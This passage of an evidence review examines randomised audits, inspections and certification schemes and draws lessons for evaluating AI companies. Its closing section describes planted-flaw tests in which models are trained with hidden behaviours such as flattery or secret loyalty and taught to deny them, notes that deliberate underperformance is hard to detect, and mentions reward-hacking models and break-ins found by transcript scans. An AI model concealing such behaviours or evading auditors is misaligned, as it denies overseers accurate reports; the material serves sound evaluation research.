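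The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why average pollution fell without many more factories complying. Readings up to one and a half times the limit led to a closure warning or a cut in water or electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with over 70% for readings above ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit, and almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth.

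The researchers tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, mostly the value they assigned to avoided pollution. But they measured only two years and warned that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that neither auditors nor officials can overrule. J-PAL reports no estimate of the expansion's effect, which would be hard to measure now that the new rules cover the whole state.

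### Which part of the reform mattered

Every factory in the new system got the random auditor, the central payment and the backchecks, and later the accuracy bonus, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing every combination of the four would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group to distinguish the combinations.

Some combinations also make little sense. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even if a central fund paid the fee. Without backchecks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money. Many auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements if they had been randomly assigned at the old price.

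Reported pollution at factories in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year. The control group had no such jump. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but another change at those factories at the same time could also explain the jump.

The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading backchecked became more accurate at other factories, perhaps because they realised that someone might be checking there too.

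Higher pay alone probably did little, since the same firms kept reporting falsely elsewhere while they had the extra income. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Evidence from finance supports the concern about who pays. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies had more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, so other differences between the agencies could have contributed. In Gujarat, the researchers also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but that incentive clearly wasn't enough to keep auditors honest under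 the old system.

If an AI company let someone else assign its evaluators but kept paying them itself, and nobody repeated their tests, it would be adopting only one part of the Gujarat reform. The experiment doesn't show what that part achieves on its own.

### Why doubling inspections did less

The separate trial tested a simpler reform, sending government inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at 480 factories chosen by lottery and compared them with another 480. The sample included the 473 factories from the audit experiment, and 117 factories got both reforms.

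The extra inspections had little effect. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that the share of readings within the limit rose from about 61% to 65% at factories without the new audits, a borderline statistically significant change. Average pollution fell by 0.02 standard deviations at factories that hadn't received a reminder letter, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.15.

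The extra visits, which were assigned at random, probably went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the factories the regulator punished severely. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which factories were in the trial and responded to similar findings in similar ways, so lax enforcement doesn't explain the weak result.

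The two reforms therefore changed different steps between a violation and a fix. Extra inspections gave the regulator more access, often to factories where it would find nothing it was likely to punish. The new audits made the reports from existing visits truthful, including at the dirtiest factories, so the audit reform could succeed without more visits.

The contrast between the audits and the inspections is uncertain. Both reforms raised compliance with the limit by similar amounts, 2.7 points for the audits and 3.7 for the inspections. The audits did better only on average pollution, and the confidence intervals for those two effects overlap. About half of the factories in the inspection trial were of a kind that didn't need an audit, and they might have responded differently to one. Factories with both reforms complied no more often than factories with only one, though the data are too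 noisy to rule out a benefit from combining them.

Finding a violation often started a longer process. The supplement describes one factory that the regulator inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the next January. The factory installed new equipment within about two weeks. Inspectors returned twice and apparently found the remedy inadequate, and the regulator ordered another closure in May. The factory then changed its production process, and the regulator let it reopen in June. A measure that counted any action on a finding as a success would have recorded one in January, five months too early.

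Shortly before the final measurements, the regulator also sent some factories a letter reminding them of their limits. The letter had no significant effect.

### Choosing where to inspect

Duflo and colleagues used their data to model how factories weigh the cost of cleaning up against the risk of a penalty. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate depends on the model, but there is direct evidence that the regulator could identify heavy polluters. Control-group factories that exceeded a pollution limit more than fivefold in the researchers' final survey got about 0.67 more inspections over the following year than comparable factories within the limits. The average was 1.4 inspections. The regulator had never seen the survey readings, so it must have had other information.

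The regulator still had poor information, which affects how it should target inspections. In the simulations, a regulator that could observe little did best by concentrating on the few factories it most suspected. If it could predict pollution better, it did best by spreading its visits more widely, because it could then also reach moderately dirty factories that were cheap to clean up.

*A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the planned study of federal OSHA inspections, aimed partly to find out where inspections help most. The same researchers later estimated that OSHA could have prevented considerably more injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used statistical predictions to choose the sites.

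Targeting makes inspections more useful but brings back selection bias. A regulator can combine targeted and random inspections. With 100 inspections, it might send 80 to the sites it suspects most and choose the other 20 at random from the rest. The random 20 show how common problems are at sites nobody suspects. If the regulator also tracks sites that weren't drawn, it has a comparison group for those 20.

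Penalties matter as much as targeting. J-PAL describes a later experiment with 344 factories in the Gujarati city of Surat, all with equipment that continuously reported their particle emissions. A lottery put half of them into a market where factories trade permits to pollute. Their emissions fell by 20% to 30% compared with the others. Both groups had monitors, so monitoring alone can't explain the difference. The market put a price on each unit of pollution, whereas the old rules mostly punished extreme emissions.

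### Safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected sites, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale, so in percentages they would be about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

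In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said the study counted injured workers' insurance claims because inspectors often tell companies to keep better injury logs. In the late 1980s, recorded injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

The researchers also checked whether inspections harmed the companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment rose by 2.7% relative to the comparison group, with an interval from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker because the interval runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. Inspections could have noticeably reduced sales without the study detecting it.

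Levine described the study as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation, but a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated the evidence "moderate". The inspection agency had chosen sites at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and number of employees. Inspectors had some discretion to skip sites, so some companies in the comparison group may have been randomly selected but never inspected. That could bias the result if inspectors skipped certain kinds of company. However, the two groups had similar injury rates and trends beforehand, which makes a large bias less likely.

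The benefits lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Levine very roughly estimated that each inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over that time. This estimate assumes that all injury costs fell by 26%, as insurance costs did, and would be much smaller if they fell by 9.4%, as injuries did. The study covered only single-site companies with at least ten employees. It also did not measure whether fear of an inspection made companies more careful, so it may understate the inspection programme's total effect.

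### Clinics in Kenya

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) reports a test of a much tougher system in Kenya, where the researchers worked with the government to introduce regular inspections of health facilities in three counties. Before the reform, about 4% of facilities were inspected each year. Under the new rules, inspectors used a checklist of 471 items on patient safety. A facility that scored 10% or less, or had no valid licence, faced immediate closure. One with a higher score, up to 60%, got a deadline to improve. Before the reform, 97% of facilities had scored 60% or less.

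Closing a clinic sends its patients elsewhere, so comparing individual facilities would have been misleading. The researchers grouped 1,348 facilities into 273 local markets and randomised whole markets, which let them capture displacement between neighbouring clinics. Unlicensed private clinics in inspected markets were 8.9 percentage points more likely to close, and visits to public facilities rose by 19%. But some of the closed clinics reopened and new unlicensed ones opened, so unlicensed clinics as a group ended up with about as many patients as before. A study that followed only the original clinics would have missed the new ones.

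Checklist scores rose by 0.49 standard deviations, or about six points out of 100 based on the spread of scores before the trial. Nearly all of the improvement happened within facilities that stayed open. The gain was larger in private facilities (0.58) than in public ones (0.31), but the public facilities improved without extra money. The reform cost roughly $300 per facility. A mentoring scheme for private clinics in Tanzania cost more than $8,000 per clinic and produced about half the gain seen in comparable Kenyan facilities. Prices didn't rise for the average patient, and people used health facilities as much as before.

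In some of the inspected markets, inspectors also posted a letter grade from A to D where patients could see it. Facilities with posted grades did not improve detectably more than inspected facilities without them, which faced only the threat of closure, even though 79% of facilities were in markets with at least four to choose from.

The study's main weakness is that it measured success with the inspectors' own checklist. The researchers' team did the scoring independently, three to eight months after the inspections ended, and the largest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies, which are expensive to fake. But a clinic could gain points for a new sink that its staff rarely use. Before the reform, health workers followed hand hygiene rules only 2% of the time, compared with 87% for safe injection rules. The trial also didn't measure infections or deaths, because Kenya's records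 are too incomplete. Better-equipped clinics probably infect fewer patients, but the size of that benefit is unknown.

The inspectors were also unusual, and an ordinary inspectorate might do worse. The government selected the 12 best candidates after a training course, and a monitoring system tracked their work. Only about 2% of clinic managers' comments about the inspections mentioned corruption.

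### Village roads in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's 2007 experiment studied theft from village road projects in Indonesia. The government told randomly chosen villages in advance that its auditors would definitely examine their project, while other villages faced only the usual small chance of an audit. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken measured the missing money as the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending. Duflo and colleagues cite the study as an example of measuring corruption by comparing a report with an independent estimate, as they did in their own backchecks.

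Less money went missing in the villages that expected an audit, but relatives of project officials became more likely to get paid work on the roads. Officials seem to have partly replaced corruption that auditors could detect with a kind that was harder to prove, so looking only at the missing money would overstate the benefit of audits.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Who chose the auditor or inspector | Possible penalty | Was harm itself measured? | Effect |
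|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new audits | The researchers, by lottery | Closure or loss of utilities, mostly for extreme pollution | Pollution yes, damage to health no | False compliance down 80%; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Gujarat, extra inspections | The regulator, with a lottery for the extra visits | The same | Pollution yes, damage to health no | Compliance up about 4 points; little change in average pollution |
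| California | The state safety agency | Citations and fines | Yes, injuries | Injuries down 9.4%; injury costs down 26% |
| Kenya | The government | Warnings and closure | No, a safety checklist | Checklist score up 0.49 standard deviations |
| Indonesia | The government | Public exposure and possible prosecution | Yes, missing money | Less money missing; more jobs for officials' relatives |

In these trials, no inspected party in the group that got the safeguard chose its inspector, and someone with legal power could always act on the result. The studies therefore provide little evidence about voluntary audits that a company commissions for itself. The closest evidence comes from the control group in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors for legally required audits, and the auditors concealed about two-thirds of the violations.

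Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because a fall of 0.21 standard deviations in pollution and a rise of 0.49 in a checklist score have no common unit. The trials also differed in too many ways to attribute the difference between any two trials' results to a single feature.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

The incentive problem in Gujarat also exists in AI, where companies often choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Most of the remedies could also work for AI. A central fund could pay AI evaluators a flat fee, a lottery could assign them to companies, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests without warning.

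Repeating a test is harder for AI than for wastewater. In Gujarat, the backchecker used the same equipment at the same pipe about ten days later. An AI company may have changed its model or monitoring by then, and the second team would need the same access as the first. The company would have to save the version that the first evaluator examined, along with its settings and safeguards. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the results differed because the first evaluator was dishonest or because the system had changed.

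AI also has no equivalent of the legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, which allowed the researchers to identify false audits. Two honest evaluators could see the same behaviour in a model and disagree about whether it amounts to subversion. Backchecks can still show whether an evaluator ran the tests and reported the results accurately, but not whether a model that passed was safe.

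The larger gap is in enforcement. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the trial, and even then only the dirtiest factories responded to honest audits. The White House accord of September 2026 imposes no legal penalties. If AI evaluators became as truthful as Gujarat's auditors but nothing happened to a company with a bad report, the Gujarat results suggest that reports would improve but harm would fall little, unless customers, investors or the company's own board pressed it to change.

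Action limits are closer to what these inspectors checked. A rule that no agent may delete live data without approval is specific enough for an inspector to test on the spot, much like a rule that a machine must have a guard. Thousands of businesses run agents, so a regulator could choose which ones to inspect at random, as Cal/OSHA did, and count the databases lost after the inspections.

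## When certificates and test scores do and do not track real harm

Certificates, ratings and grades are far more common than randomised audits. A buyer wants to know whether a better mark is associated with less harm, while a government deciding whether to set up a certification scheme needs to know whether the scheme itself reduces harm. These two questions can have different answers.

Suppose 50 careful companies each lose one database a year to their AI agents, and 50 careless ones each lose three. If the careful companies alone earn a certificate and no company changes its behaviour, the certificate predicts harm well but prevents none. Now suppose the careless companies improve to get certified, and their losses also fall to one database each a year. The scheme prevents 100 losses a year, but the certificate no longer helps predict which companies will lose databases, because they all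 have it.

Car inspections in Norway show how a check can find a real sign of danger without reducing harm. *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Christensen and Elvik in which inspected cars had fewer defects, and cars with fewer defects had fewer accidents. Yet inspections had no direct effect on accidents. Christensen and Elvik suggested that drivers may take more care in a car they know is faulty. Alternatively, people who neglect their cars may also drive badly, which repairs wouldn't change.

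### Crash-test ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates how well cars protect the people inside. In the original version of its side-impact test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the car at 31 miles per hour. The institute uses dummies the size of small women to estimate the likely injuries, then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

IIHS side-impact ratings predict driver deaths well. *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 64% less likely. All the cars had side airbags, and the analysis controlled for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Careful drivers may prefer well-rated cars, which could explain part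 of the gap.

The institute's small-overlap test, in which only the front corner of the car hits an obstacle, has a much weaker link to deaths. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, which could be due to chance. The link may be weak because the study counted deaths in all frontal crashes, many of which don't resemble the test. For example, if corner crashes caused a quarter of frontal-crash deaths and good design halved those deaths, total frontal-crash deaths would fall by only 12.5%.

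Neither comparison shows that the ratings led manufacturers to build safer cars, because cars might have improved anyway. Better evidence comes from 2016, when the institute ran the corner test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The untested side serves as a comparison within the same car, and the gap suggests that manufacturers strengthened the driver's side because of the test but did little to protect the passenger.

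A rating becomes less informative as more cars earn the top mark. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that, on most measures, at least 75% of the cars were within the range for a good rating. The underlying measurements still tracked drivers' risk of death, so a tougher test could encourage further improvement. An AI evaluator who publishes only a pass or a fail would also hide the measurements behind the result.

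### Compulsory vehicle inspections

Many US states once required regular safety inspections of cars and later dropped them, which lets researchers study what happens when a safeguard ends. New Jersey dropped its inspections in August 2010. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) compared New Jersey with a weighted average of states that kept theirs. For deaths in crashes involving a mechanical failure, that average was mostly Massachusetts, Virginia and Rhode Island. The study assigned each crash to the state where the car was registered, because New Jersey cars also crash in other states.

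The study found no significant increase in deaths from mechanical failure in the five years after New Jersey ended inspections, and no sign of a gap that grew as cars aged. It also repeated the calculation for 15 other states as if each had ended inspections, and New Jersey's result did not stand out. However, this check could hardly have found an effect, because with only 16 states the p-value could not fall below 1/16, or about 0.06.

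Acharya and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia over several decades. In their main estimate, states with inspections had 5.5% fewer deaths per registered car, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10.6%. Another estimate, which used more years of data but fewer control variables, was 2.8% fewer deaths, with a 90% confidence interval that started at zero. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* discloses that CITA, an association of vehicle-inspection organisations, partly supported the research.

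The 5.5% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that police recorded a vehicle defect in just over 3% of fatal accidents. Preventing all of those accidents would save fewer lives than the estimate implies. Acharya and colleagues believe that officers miss many defects because they have more urgent work at the scene. If they are wrong, the true effect is probably near the bottom of the interval.

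The paper's evidence that inspections caused the difference relies on instruments, which are factors that should affect deaths only by changing whether a state has inspections. The paper uses the shares of fatal accidents that involved speeding and drunk driving three years earlier. But Acharya and colleagues themselves expect states to respond to such accidents with more policing and safer roads, which would reduce deaths with or without inspections. The instruments therefore can't isolate the effect of inspections.

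Hoagland and Woolley also describe an experiment in Norway that gives more direct evidence. Fosser (1992) assigned over 200,000 vehicles to yearly inspections, one inspection in three years, or no inspections beyond the random checks that already existed. The three groups had similar accident rates. Norwegian cars and drivers may differ from American ones, and cars have changed since then. Hoagland and Woolley cite an earlier suggestion that American inspections worked until the late 1970s and then stopped helping, probably because cars had become more reliable. If so, even a sound study of a safeguard can go out of date when the technology changes.

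American legislators are still arguing about whether vehicle inspections reduce crashes. In *Follow Up Testimony* to Vermont's legislature, Collin (2026) called the research on inspections and crash rates inconclusive. New Hampshire had decided to end its inspections, but a federal judge blocked the repeal.

### Hospital accreditation

US hospitals need outside approval to receive payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A hospital can pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using about 4.2 million admissions.

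| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The confidence interval for the difference in medical deaths runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Lam and colleagues had set a stricter threshold for significance because they were making four main comparisons, and the difference did not meet it. They concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with deaths. Inspectors visited both groups of hospitals, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and doesn't show that inspecting hospitals is useless.

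Selection bias could have distorted the comparison in either direction. Lam and colleagues expected richer hospitals to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is. In the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), Pellegrini argued that Lam's study was biased against accreditation because large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients. The study adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but its billing data didn't show how severe each illness was. It also adjusted for teaching status, but the Joint Commission had accredited 216 major teaching hospitals and the state-inspected group had none, so no adjustment could show how a major teaching hospital would do under state inspection.

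Pellegrini also objected to calling the differences modest. Over 3 million patients, a difference of 0.4 percentage points is 12,000 deaths, with a confidence interval of 3,000 to 24,000. Accreditation prevented those deaths only if it caused the difference.

A more convincing study, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017), compared each hospital with itself, covering 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive unannounced, so patients admitted in the week of a visit should be much like those admitted two weeks earlier. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspection weeks (interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching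 hospitals, it was 0.38 points lower (interval 0.03 to 0.74).

To check whether chance could explain the result, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Yet the researchers found no significant change in *C. difficile* infections, deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, or two standard measures of patient safety. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller reports that the researchers suggested being watched made staff more vigilant in general. If so, inspections saved lives in ways that an inspector would not have recorded on a checklist.

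The reduction in deaths disappeared after the inspectors left. The Joint Commission visits every 18 to 36 months, so at most about one week in 78 is an inspection week. Averaged over the whole period, a 0.12 percentage point reduction in mortality during that week prevents at most about 1.5 deaths per 100,000 admissions. But this design can't detect any lasting benefit of accreditation, because such a benefit would be present in every week.

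*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes with accreditation and five that did not. This tally gives weak designs the same weight as strong ones. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of accreditation from that of better treatments introduced over the same years. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group and found no consistent improvement, and deaths in hospital rose. Deaths also rose among heart-attack patients, whose condition is always serious, which makes it less likely that the overall rise came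 from sicker patients choosing accredited hospitals.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. They estimated the fall in hospitalisations at about 20% compared with the rest of California. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) put it at 13.1%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide went on to adopt restaurant grading, and people cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers identified.

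Those researchers were Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They became suspicious while planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospitalisations there varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and they wanted to know why a fall had been so clear in Los Angeles. They obtained records going back to 1983, whereas Jin and Leslie had used only 1995 to 1999.

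The longer records showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Hospitalisations in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and then fell as the outbreak faded. Jin and Leslie had compared the county with the whole of California, where the outbreak was milder on average, so they mistook the end of the outbreak for an effect of grading. Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. They applied the original method to other Southern California counties and found almost the same benefit, even though those counties had not changed their grading.

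Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. Their model assumed that these and food-borne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they did not. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and accounted for the outbreak, the effect of grading disappeared. They say the same problems affect the 13.1% estimate.

The reanalysis could have missed a small reduction in illness from grading because the data vary so much. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners. If those findings are correct, grading changed how restaurants and customers behaved without any detectable effect on illness.

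Diners also learn little from a grade if almost every restaurant has the top one. NBC San Diego reported that 96.4% of grades in Los Angeles County were A, compared with 57.5% in Santa Clara County. This doesn't show that restaurants in Los Angeles County are cleaner, because inspectors there typically deduct four points out of 100 for a major violation, while those in Santa Clara County deduct eight.

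### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European rules required a private certifier to approve the company's quality system and the design of its implants before it could sell them. PIP paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper silicone that nobody had approved for medical use.

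TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The fraud lasted until March 2010, when French government inspectors found the unapproved silicone after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A review for England's health service in 2012 concluded that PIP implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence of a long-term risk to health. A court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

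TÜV Rheinland could have sent auditors without warning, compared PIP's purchases of approved silicone with its sales, or analysed the gel from an implant on the market. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the rules did not generally require a certifier to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless it had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years.

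The PIP implant case shows how a company can keep a certificate while selling a product that doesn't match it, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would take surprise tests of implants from many certified companies, including companies not under suspicion.

### Why some marks work better than others

A certificate or test score predicts harm best when the test resembles the harm. For example, a side-impact test damages a dummy much as a real crash injures a driver. Hospital accreditors mostly check whether a hospital has suitable facilities, staff and procedures, and Lam and colleagues suggest this may be why accreditation had so little association with deaths.

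The test also has to measure results separately for the groups at risk. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in many industries, reports that a US government programme tested face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When the programme measured them in 2019, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, a difference that good overall scores had not shown.

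Advance notice is most harmful when a firm can improve temporarily. PIP could hide its silicone for a day, and hospital staff could be more vigilant for a week. A car manufacturer has years to prepare for a crash test, but its preparations become part of the car that people buy. AI companies can prepare in both ways. A company that fixes a flaw in its model before an evaluation has made a lasting improvement, at least until it replaces the model. If it assigns extra staff to watch its agents during the evaluation, the benefit may end when the evaluators leave.

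Publishing a mark adds pressure only if buyers or others with influence act on it. In Kenya, clinics that had to display their grades did no better than clinics that were inspected but did not have to display them. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards for US nursing homes made patients only slightly more likely to choose better-rated homes. They also cite research which found that hospitals became more selective about patients in response to report cards for heart surgery, and that the overall effect was harmful. An AI company could likewise improve its incident record by turning away customers with risky but valuable uses.

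A certifier has to look beyond the documents a company chooses to show. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of HireVue, which sells automated job-interview software. The auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also controlled what was said publicly about the results and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading them. Such an audit could show that the documents were in order, but a job applicant would learn little from it about whether the software was fair.

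### Which design features have evidence behind them

Raji and colleagues also collected research on individual features of audits. The evidence is much stronger for some features than for others.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm doesn't choose or pay the auditor | Audits in Gujarat became more accurate; car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones | In Gujarat, other changes came at the same time |
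| The auditor sells the firm no other services | Emissions testers with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed | One study of expert reports on takeovers found no loss of quality |
| Auditors rotate | In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before | New auditors know less about the firm, and the results of compulsory rotation are mixed |
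| Visits are unannounced | Patients at 205 English hospitals found them cleaner during inspection periods; surprise visits to nursing homes gave better information on care | Announced visits may be better for finding organisational problems |
| Auditors get full access | Audits missed major violations partly because managers had screened the information | This comes from an analysis of one auditing company |
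| Auditors are well trained | Training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial | Licensing, which is a separate requirement, has often had no detectable effect on quality |
| Results are public | One study found that restaurants complied better with food-safety rules | Other studies of similar schemes found no benefit |

Most of this evidence concerns audit quality, such as whether auditors find violations and report them honestly. Those are necessary steps towards preventing harm, but a well-trained, independent auditor can still check the wrong thing. The hospital cleanliness result shows that hospitals improve for inspections. It is weaker support for surprise visits than it looks, because it does not show that they keep hospitals clean afterwards.

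The features may also depend on one another. Raji and colleagues point out that access might help only if the auditor is independent, and most studies examine one feature at a time. An auditor who sees everything but needs the company's next contract may still keep quiet, while an independent auditor with no access has little to report. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some way to see confidential information, so they reject trade secrecy as a reason to keep auditors out.

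Limited publication can still have some of the benefits of full publication. The US board that inspects financial auditors keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. OpenAI's principles also allow time for a fix before an evaluator publishes a problem. Such a deadline gives a company a reason to act, but anyone judging the system by its published findings will mainly see problems that companies failed to fix. To measure whether the deadline works, the evaluator would also have to report the total number of problems, including those it never describes publicly.

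## Testing whether AI evaluators would find a serious problem

An evaluator who reports no serious flaw may have examined a safe model or missed the flaw in a dangerous one. Counting reported flaws can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. In a planted test, one team trains a particular flaw into a model, then checks whether other people can find it without being told what it is.

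### How to plant a flaw

The team that plants the flaw has to confirm that the training worked by testing both the altered model and the original in situations that should bring the flaw out. Otherwise the evaluators could be faulted for missing a flaw the model doesn't have. The evaluators then get a fixed amount of time and access, and submit written findings before they learn what, if anything, was planted. Someone who took no part in the search judges whether the findings match the flaw. Some of the models should contain no planted flaw, because an evaluator who always reports a problem would otherwise look better than one who reports only what the evidence supports.

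Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind in 2025, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each copy has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty in geopolitics. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The altered models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods, one of which worked better. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and method of discouraging confessions.

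The evaluator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. The most useful extra tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had another model write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format.

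That average combines very different results for the two ways of planting a flaw. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of investigations of models trained on documents. The overall figure implies a rate of about 31% for models trained on conversations. A detection rate therefore depends as much on the planted flaws as on the evaluator. Neither method used rewards, which is how a model learns to cheat in a badly designed training environment. Anthropic's model trained on 80 environments that allowed cheating would be a useful target for a future test.

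The 58% figure is also a poor estimate of how well a human evaluator would do on a real model. The agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten without losing a point. A company would soon stop listening to an evaluator who reported nine false problems for every real one. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget for each investigation, so a stronger investigator might find more.

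Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools that revealed good evidence when tested separately did not help the agent. The agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or had the evidence but drew no useful hypothesis from it. A company that wants to know whether its evaluators would find a flaw should therefore test the whole evaluation, including the people, and not only the tools. Some of the planted flaws should involve a model deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do, because this has generally been hard to detect.

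### Calculating a detection rate from a few trials

Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents is a small real example. The company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed another set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The original scan had therefore caught three of the four known incidents.

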